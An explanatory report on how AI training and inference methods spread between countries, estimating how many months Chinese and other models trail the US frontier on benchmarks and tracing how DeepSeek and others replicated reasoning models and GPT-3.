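# How quickly AI algorithmic advances spread between countries

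## What counts as an algorithmic advance, and how it crosses a border

AI laboratories improve their models partly by buying more chips and partly by finding better methods of training and running them. Algorithmic diffusion is the spread of these methods, after some delay, to laboratories in other countries. The delay matters most between the United States, which has most of the leading developers, and China, which has many of their closest followers. The US government has tried to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, but methods are much harder to stop at a border because they can travel in a paper, a file or an engineer's memory.

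### Compute, data and algorithms

A developer makes a model from three inputs. *Compute* is the amount of arithmetic the developer's chips can perform. *Data* is the text, code, images and worked problems the model learns from. *Algorithms* are the methods that turn the other two into a working model: the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), and any further training. Cottier (2022), in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, counts talent as a fourth input and thinks it is closest to algorithms, which makes sense because much of the know-how is in engineers' heads.

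Better methods can substitute for more chips. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose two laboratories each own 10,000 identical chips, and one finds a method that produces a model of the same quality with half the arithmetic. Its effective compute doubles, so it can do what would otherwise take 20,000 chips. Once the other laboratory learns the method, their effective compute is equal again.

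An algorithmic advance can achieve the same capability with less compute or more capability with the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for both kinds of gain. The compute savings can become large within a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a threefold gain each year cuts the number of H100s (a data-centre chip from Nvidia) that a model needs from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

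The constant doubling in the example is a simplification, because the gain from a new method can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as f(C), the factor for which training the new way with compute C/f(C) matches training the old way with compute C. In the example, f(C) is always 2. The team trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a loose target for predicting text and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Most of the smaller improvements they tried gave a modest gain, usually below a factor of two, that stayed much the same at every size.

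These models were tiny, none above 29 million parameters, so any figure for a commercial model is an extrapolation. If the pattern holds at larger scale, a country with few chips that copies a method like the Transformer will gain less from it than the country that invented it.

### What an algorithmic insight is

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a security study from the American research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance or ease of deployment of AI systems. The definition covers both ideas and their working implementations. It excludes chips, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes textbook knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation. A new and better way of cleaning training data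 therefore counts as an insight, but the data itself does not.

Algorithmic insights can be sorted by the stage at which a developer uses them. Some apply before or during the main training run. The "Chinchilla" result of 2022, for example, concerns how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Developers had been training very large models on relatively little text, and the result showed that they should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Other insights apply after the main run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it further towards the ones they prefer. Others apply at inference, when the finished model is answering users. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so the user gets the large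 model's answer sooner.

The stage of training that a leaked insight improves affects who can use it. A better recipe for the main training run helps only a laboratory that can afford such a run. Methods for the later stages are usually cheap, and a small team can apply them to a model that someone else has trained and released.

### Why some insights leak faster than others

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that vary between insights. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. The table below applies their questions to the Chinchilla rule, imagined as a company secret, and to a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The answers are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

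| Property | Question | One-sentence scaling rule | Large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | One sentence, which anyone can remember | Tens of thousands of lines; a thief has to copy files |
| Access | Who must know it to do their job? | Everyone who plans a training run | Many engineers, though most need only their own part |
| Medium | Where does it reside? | Heads, slides, chat messages | Code, settings files and the habits of a team |
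| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Partly: a model's speed and price hint at its size | Hardly at all |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and chips? | On almost any language model | Poorly, without the original chips and data systems |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | Until another laboratory runs the same experiment | Until the team redesigns it; no rival will hit on it in one step |

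An employee can reveal a scaling rule in conversation, and the listener can apply it to the next training run. Someone who steals a tenth of a pipeline gains very little, and even someone who steals all of it may need the people who wrote it to make it run. Those people have *tacit knowledge*, know-how that papers and code do not fully record.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains, so companies cannot count on their most valuable insights being the hardest to leak. Their example is the attention mechanism central to the Transformer, which changed the whole field and which someone could reveal in an overheard phone call. Their conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, based on a literature search and the views of 20 specialists, most of them in security and only one listed under AI research.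 The history of the Transformer supports it, at least for the largest advance of the past decade.

A single advance can also fit both cases. Anyone who uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, can see that such a model is possible, so the idea gets out on the day of release. The recipe for training one stays inside the company, and rivals still have to find it.

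### Insights and stolen weights

Public debate about AI theft often centres on *weights*, the trained parameters of a finished model, which a developer stores as a file. A thief who has the file and enough chips can run the model immediately, without doing any research. But the theft provides only that one model, which newer ones will overtake.

An insight has no immediate value but may become far more valuable later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF. A rival who had obtained the technique before its inventors described it in public would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model it trained from then on markedly more useful. A rival without the chips, data and capable engineers to train language models could do little with the technique except sell it to someone who had them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research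 group that tracks trends in AI, points out that even a company that understood a competitor's method perfectly on the day of release would still need a new training run of perhaps three months.

Good methods can nevertheless get much more out of limited hardware. According to the RAND report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute. Algorithmic innovations explain at least part of that result. However, the often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run, and analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so DeepSeek still relied on substantial hardware.

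The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since engineers who have a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

### Five channels

Methods reach other countries by five main routes.

Publication is the oldest way for an advance to cross a border. Researchers describe a method in a paper, technical report or released code that anyone can read. Rivals can also learn from a bare announcement that an approach works and is worth their money.

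Algorithmic advances also cross borders when developers release open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model, and engineers can study its design, though the developer may keep the training data and much of the training method private.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the original, strict sense, the new model is trained on the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next word. In the looser sense now common in policy debates, which is also the one that matters between rival companies, it is trained only on the finished text. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies do this to American models, but calls it far from the only factor at work. Distillation fits awkwardly on this list because it passes on a model's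 abilities but not necessarily the methods its makers used.

Researchers also change employers, and some move abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop people from taking their general expertise to the next job.

The last channel is theft and leaks, which runs from state espionage to gossip between friends at competing laboratories.

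A method can also appear in two countries without crossing a border. In what Cottier calls multiple discovery, two groups read the same earlier work and independently arrive at the same idea. This makes diffusion harder to measure, because from outside, a rediscovery six months later looks the same as a copy made in six months.

### Measuring the delay

"How far behind is China?" can mean several different things, and a made-up timeline helps to separate them.

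- Month 0: laboratory A gets a new training method to work and tells nobody.
- Month 8: A releases a model that uses it, and outsiders learn that the method works.
- Month 12: laboratory B, in another country, has its own working version.
- Month 15: B releases a model that matches the scores of A's model from month 8.

The *concealment period* runs from the first successful use to the moment outsiders learn that the method works, here eight months. The *replication period* runs from that moment to a working version in another laboratory, here four. The two together make the *method lag*, twelve months. The *capability lag* is the time between the frontier reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Outsiders can date the frontier only by A's release, so they would put it at seven months, from month 8 to month 15. (A *capability gap* is something else again: the difference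 in score between two models on the same date, in points and not in months.)

A benchmark comparison thus misses the concealment period. It can also mislead in the other direction, since B might have matched A's scores with more chips or through distillation, without learning the method. Estimates of the lag also vary with what counts as catching up. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published it in May 2020, while a successful, deliberate replication with openly released weights took 23 months and came from Meta. Neither figure is strictly a method lag, and neither involves a rival state, but the first could be used to argue that diffusion is fast and the second that it is slow.

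Replication periods are easier to find than concealment periods because they start with a public event. An Epoch AI essay gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its architecture had built a system that scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. The essay also reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, about two weeks after the announcement. Its author finds this plausible but warns that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The two weeks would therefore cover only the replication period, and the concealment period, and so the method lag, would still be unknown.

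### Why the speed matters to a limit on chips

Some proposals for international agreements on AI include a *compute cap*, an agreed limit on the AI computing power a country may hold or use, which inspectors would check by finding and counting chips. Counting chips would not detect a better algorithm. If two countries hold the same permitted number of chips and one secretly doubles its efficiency, it has twice the effective compute of the other until the method spreads. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few of them. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue.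 Proving that a method works at full scale takes far more hardware, and Scher suggests that inspectors could also read the code of large training runs or test models for unexplained gains, but a cap on chips does not by itself provide for those checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that any threshold has to keep falling, because less hardware is enough for a dangerous model as methods improve. Fast diffusion would shorten the advantage of a country that kept a method to itself, but it would also put the more efficient method within reach of countries that never signed.

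## How many months countries trail each other on benchmarks

The capability lag is the easiest delay to measure, because the dates when the frontier and the follower reached a given level are both public. After a follower releases a model, testers run it on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks) and look up when a frontier model first scored as well. Epoch AI does this day by day, on a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

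### From scores to months

One benchmark makes a poor ruler over several years. The best models soon get nearly every question right, testers switch to something harder, and old and new models end up with scores on different tests. Epoch gets round this by fitting one statistical model to all the results together, an approach that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The predicted score is

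score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right, and a larger α means that scores climb faster around that point. Because the benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, scores 150.

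Epoch AI calculates the lag between China and the United States for each day since 2023. It finds the best Chinese model available that day and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The headline figure is the average of these daily lags.

Two methods give similar estimates of how far Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, trailed American models. The first converts the gap in scores into time. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, K3 has 157.33 points, 5.15 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model on K3's release day, with 162.48. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so 5.15 points is equivalent to 0.37 of a year, or a little over four months. The second method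 finds when an American model first beat K3's score. That model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March, 133 days before K3. The two methods will not always agree so well, because the frontier rises in jumps and 14 points a year is a trend line through them.

Both dates are release dates, so the four-month gap excludes any time the developers kept their models secret before release. Epoch warns that the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models.

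### The American lead over China

Every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 was American, and Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

The daily average lag is usually longer than the lag on the day of a release, because the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model. The table below gives the release-day lag for eight Chinese models that set a national record, calculated from Epoch's September 2026 scores. Each lag starts at the release of the first American model with a higher score, without the one-point allowance.

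| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to score higher | Months behind | Points behind the frontier that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 | 2.7 |
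| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 | 5.2 |

China's lag behind the US shrank from 14 months to about one month by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its counterpart to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The lag then widened to more than seven months by the end of 2025 and has since fallen to between four and six months.

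The one-month low is uncertain, because Epoch's published minimum for the period is four months and the two calculations use different editions of the scores. The late-2025 high depends on whether the one-point allowance is applied. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.6 points below o3, so with the allowance it counts as level with o3 and is 5.7 months behind instead of 7.5. The gap falls and later rises under either rule, but differences of a month or two are not reliable.

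The last two columns show that a model's gap in points often doesn't match its lag in months. DeepSeek-V2 was three points and almost 14 months behind, while DeepSeek-V3 was nearly ten points but only three months behind. The frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so a model with a slightly lower score could be many months behind. In late 2024 the first reasoning models raised the frontier by several points at a time, so a model could be far behind in score but only a few months late. The lag in months therefore depends heavily on how fast the leaders were improving when the follower's model came out.

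### Why eight points made only four months

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag between open and closed models is close to the lag between the two countries. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about seven points. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of eight points for the period since January, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

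Those two numbers seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier should take almost seven months to gain eight points. Epoch compares the size of the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones depends on its rule for catching up. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch draws many random samples from them and recalculates every model's score each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these samples, so it can count even if it is probably still behind. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

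Most of the remaining difference exists because the frontier was rising faster than its long-run average at the time. It rose 6.6 points between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, it gains eight points in a little over five months.

The same rule would understate Kimi K3's lag. K3's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7, which includes GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 158.6. K3 would almost certainly count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which led until 23 April, and its lag would drop from over four months to less than three. Six months is the better central estimate for open models in early 2026, and four months is closer to a lower bound.

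The choice of rule also helps to explain why Epoch published an average lag of seven months for Chinese models and three for open models over almost the same years. Another reason is that the open models included Meta's Llama models, which are American, and in mid-2024 Llama 3.1-405B was well ahead of any Chinese model.

### What government testers found

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

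CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated the lag at about eight months. Its method is similar to Epoch's but simpler, with no steepness term. The chance of a correct answer is σ(capability − difficulty), where each model has a capability and each question has a difficulty. CAISI weighted five fields equally (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds.

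DeepSeek's own technical report gives a very different picture. On the benchmarks the company selected, V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both around two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results diverge most where a developer could not have practised:

- On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and beat Opus 4.6 each time.
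- On a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, it scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.
- On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% and 78%.

Epoch also finds that open models in general tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it did reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch's scores, which come from different tests, also support CAISI's result. V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5, which puts it eight and a half months behind. The two-month figure therefore looks like a product of DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks.

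The eight-month lag applies to DeepSeek, but not necessarily to China as a whole. Epoch gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a higher score, 151.0. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4 and was five months behind the frontier.

Three months later, Kimi K3 led some commentators to say that China had drawn level with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. It added that American officials and executives had previously taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

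The case for parity rests on comparisons with particular American flagship models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The seven-week gap between Opus 4.8 and K3 understates the lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on Epoch's scale and came out almost three months earlier. K3 also trails Fable 5, even on a list of benchmarks that Moonshot drew up.

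The gap is wider in cyber security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI, reports two main tests. In the first, a model tries to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven of ten.

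The testers did not give the lag in months, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on the browser test. They also switched off the safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3 clearly beat GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier and reached step 11. Chinese models are gaining in this field too, though they started further behind.

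### France, the Gulf and South Korea

No other country trails the United States as closely as China does. France's Mistral AI has fallen further behind over time, based on Epoch's September 2026 scores. Under the release-day rule used for the Chinese models, Mistral Large 2 was three and a half months behind the American frontier in July 2024, and Mistral Medium 3 was nearly eight months behind in May 2025. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 points in April 2026, about the level of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which put it 16 months behind. The one-point allowance would cut that lag to 13 months, still more than double the Chinese lag at the time.

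The only Gulf models in the index are the Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, about 14 points below GPT-4, which was then six months old. The latest Falcon model listed, a small one from May 2024, scored even lower. The index includes no South Korean models. Epoch scores a model only if enough public benchmark results exist for it, so a model may be missing because nobody ran the tests. The index therefore cannot be used to estimate South Korea's lag or the Gulf's current lag.

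Some of the leading models counted as American are partly foreign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch's December 2025 data listed its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while the May 2026 tables list them as American. Its Gemini 3 Pro held the top score for three weeks in late 2025, so the United Kingdom would have led the world during that time if the model counted as British.

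### Does compute explain the gap?

A country may trail because its laboratories lack the best methods or because they lack chips, and a benchmark score doesn't separate the two causes. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay favors the chip explanation. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models), combined.

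A laboratory with a tenth of the compute can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the frontier's methods, or training on the outputs of frontier models. The essay argues that each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps frontier laboratories.

He doubts that invention does. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas. They also pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scaling laws, reasoning models and language models built on the Transformer all came from Google and OpenAI.

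Copying goes in both directions, since the frontier laboratories can read Chinese papers and take apart Chinese open-weight models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which the author takes as a sign that they still have to do their own research despite copying. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a laboratory that has heard of a rival's idea must still run experiments to make it work.

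He thinks training on a stronger model's outputs helps the most, perhaps enough to cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. He concludes that compute is the largest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and admits that the evidence is limited.

As a rough calculation, suppose the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold a year, about threefold from better methods and a little over threefold from more chips. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the chips would then be a year behind. The Chinese lag in 2026 has been four to six months, which on the same assumption corresponds to being short of effective compute by a factor of only two or three. The chip gap is therefore more than large enough to explain the lag without any secret American methods. It is harder to explain why the lag is so short. Something has made up a factor of three to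 five, which is about the gain the essay predicts from training on rivals' outputs, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of doing this. Faster growth at the frontier would shorten the predicted lag, but growth would have to exceed a hundredfold a year to bring the lag under six months.

The compute argument explains changes in the lag less well. The author guesses that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the overall compute gap has not changed much over time. But on the September 2026 scores, the lag grew from about one month to more than seven within 2025, and nothing suggests that the chip gap moved so sharply. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative guess of ten times as many for o1. On those figures, the gap was the narrowest on record despite a tenfold compute disadvantage, at a time when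 one new method, reasoning, was worth more than a lot of compute and had just become possible to copy. The author acknowledges this exception. The long-run size of the gap may well depend on chips, and its swings more on methods.

Other comparisons show how much laboratories differ in the scores they get for the compute they use. Mistral Large 2 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and its November 2024 version scored 128.8. A month later, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 with about a sixth as many operations. xAI's Grok 4, released five months before DeepSeek-V3.2, took perhaps 120 times as many operations and scored less than half a point more. These estimates cover only training runs, and the one for Grok 4 is speculative. Still, the differences are too large for compute alone to predict capability.

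Kimi K3 is evidence for the compute argument, because Moonshot closed part of the gap by building a much larger model. According to scaling01, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, which makes it by far the largest open-weight model.

Two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, allow a comparison at nearly equal compute. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b eleven days later. Epoch estimates that the Chinese model used 4.8 × 10^24 operations and the American one 4.9 × 10^24. The Chinese model scored 144.8 and the American one 140.7. Some of Alibaba's four-point lead may have come from using other companies' outputs or tuning to public benchmarks. OpenAI also had a strong incentive to keep its best methods out of a model that anyone could download and study.

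## Timelines of individual methods, from first use to foreign copies

Benchmark lags are only indirect evidence of how fast methods spread. Dating each method's concealment and replication periods is more direct. Announcements and papers usually show when outsiders learned of a method and when a copy appeared. The date of the first success mostly comes from rumour or insiders' memories, and for many methods outsiders have no date.

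### Reasoning models, from OpenAI to DeepSeek

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reporters had already written about a secret OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck, 2026), an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats Q* as the same line of work and counts ten months of secrecy. If this is right, ten months is a minimum, because the work began before it leaked. But an early experiment in 2023 may have been very different from the method that OpenAI eventually released. The secrecy was also incomplete, since rivals knew during those months that OpenAI had something, but not what it was.

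Outsiders learned a lot about o1 on release day from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a contest for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI also named the main ingredients. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward, to improve the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Two graphs showed accuracy rising with more training compute and with more thinking time, so rivals knew that increasing either would help. Several complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning showed what good working looked like. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the new models as a specialised extension of asking a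 model to think step by step, a trick users had known since 2022.

OpenAI did not publish the learning algorithm, the reward, the training problems or the amount of compute. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, but had to figure out the method themselves.

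*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did so. In deciding what to reward, the company tried a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. It gave up because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, nobody could score them reliably at scale, and the model in training learns to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. DeepSeek also tried tree search, which explores many possible continuations much as a chess program explores moves. That failed partly because the company could not train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough.

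A simpler reward worked. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code for programming problems against tests. The model also earned a reward for using the required format, but no part of the reward assessed the reasoning itself.

To turn these rewards into training, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had published in February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

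Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model learns nothing from a question if its answers are all right or all wrong.

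The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. A laboratory unaware of GRPO could probably have built a reasoning model with PPO, using more memory and computation.

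The size of the starting model mattered more. DeepSeek began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves. The method worked only after the company moved to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters. A team with only small models could easily have concluded that the idea was wrong.

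DeepSeek trained the untuned version of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, and its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. DeepSeek fixed this with four more stages: training on a few thousand polished examples, another round of reinforcement learning, training on about 800,000 filtered examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. In DeepSeek's tests, the finished R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 79.2%. On the 2025 contest, which R1 could not have seen in training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

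The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and claimed that it matched OpenAI's model on AIME. The usual figure of four months overstates the replication period because it counts to the release of R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Alibaba, also Chinese, released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week after DeepSeek's preview, within eleven weeks of o1-preview. QwQ solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems in DeepSeek's tests, against 45% for o1-preview in OpenAI's. Companies in other countries took longer. LG, in South Korea, released its EXAONE Deep models in March 2025, after six months, and France's Mistral released Magistral in June, after nine.

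Epoch AI estimates a tenfold difference in training compute between o1 and R1, but this is a poor measure of how efficiently DeepSeek reproduced the reasoning method. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the later training used relatively little compute. If both assumptions hold, most of the difference comes from the models the two companies started with.

DeepSeek may not have started its work on reasoning in response to o1. It had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, seven months before o1-preview. It also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, too early to have learned from o1's reasoning. The model scored 22% on AIME after this training, compared with 8% for the ordinary tuned version. This modest gain shows that the method works without OpenAI's outputs. It is disputed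 whether DeepSeek also used such outputs for R1. The company acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Dates for each stage of the work would help settle this, but the paper does not give them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an outside reconstruction of the project, can date the failed attempts only to the project's "early stages". If those attempts came before September 2024, DeepSeek spent the four months finishing a project already under way, and a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed longer.

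### GPT-3 and the cost of copying a published method

GPT-3's method was public from the start. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities followed nine models similar to GPT-3, including GPT-3 itself, and drew on public records and interviews or emails with about 30 specialists. A model counted as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text and took at least 10^23 operations to train. It counted as a replication if it had the same architecture as the original and scored within 2% of it. Cottier warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that all his cases come from one narrow field.

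He estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than its actual release in May 2020. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model, in December 2020 but didn't publish it until December 2021. DeepMind was therefore about eleven months behind OpenAI, counting from when OpenAI could have published GPT-3 to when DeepMind had Gopher, rather than the 19 months between their publication dates.

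Meta's OPT-175B replicated GPT-3 after 23 months, but copying it was also easier than that gap suggests. The project took 78 days. Meta had the money and skill but started late. Waiting also saved money, because newer chips helped cut the cost of the final training run from about $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for OPT-175B.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried early to replicate GPT-3 but had not matched it after two years of full access to the published method. Cottier concludes that the main obstacle for most groups was a lack of compute, followed by a lack of engineers experienced in training large models. Knowing OpenAI's exact settings saved a group copying GPT-3 only about 8% of the total compute.

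How quickly foreign versions of GPT-3 arrived depends on how strictly one counts them. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* lists the Chinese model CPM, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which came about six months after GPT-3. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Huawei's PanGu-α, in April 2021, had 200 billion, but Cottier leaves it off his list of GPT-3-like models, and parameter count alone does not show how much training a model has had.

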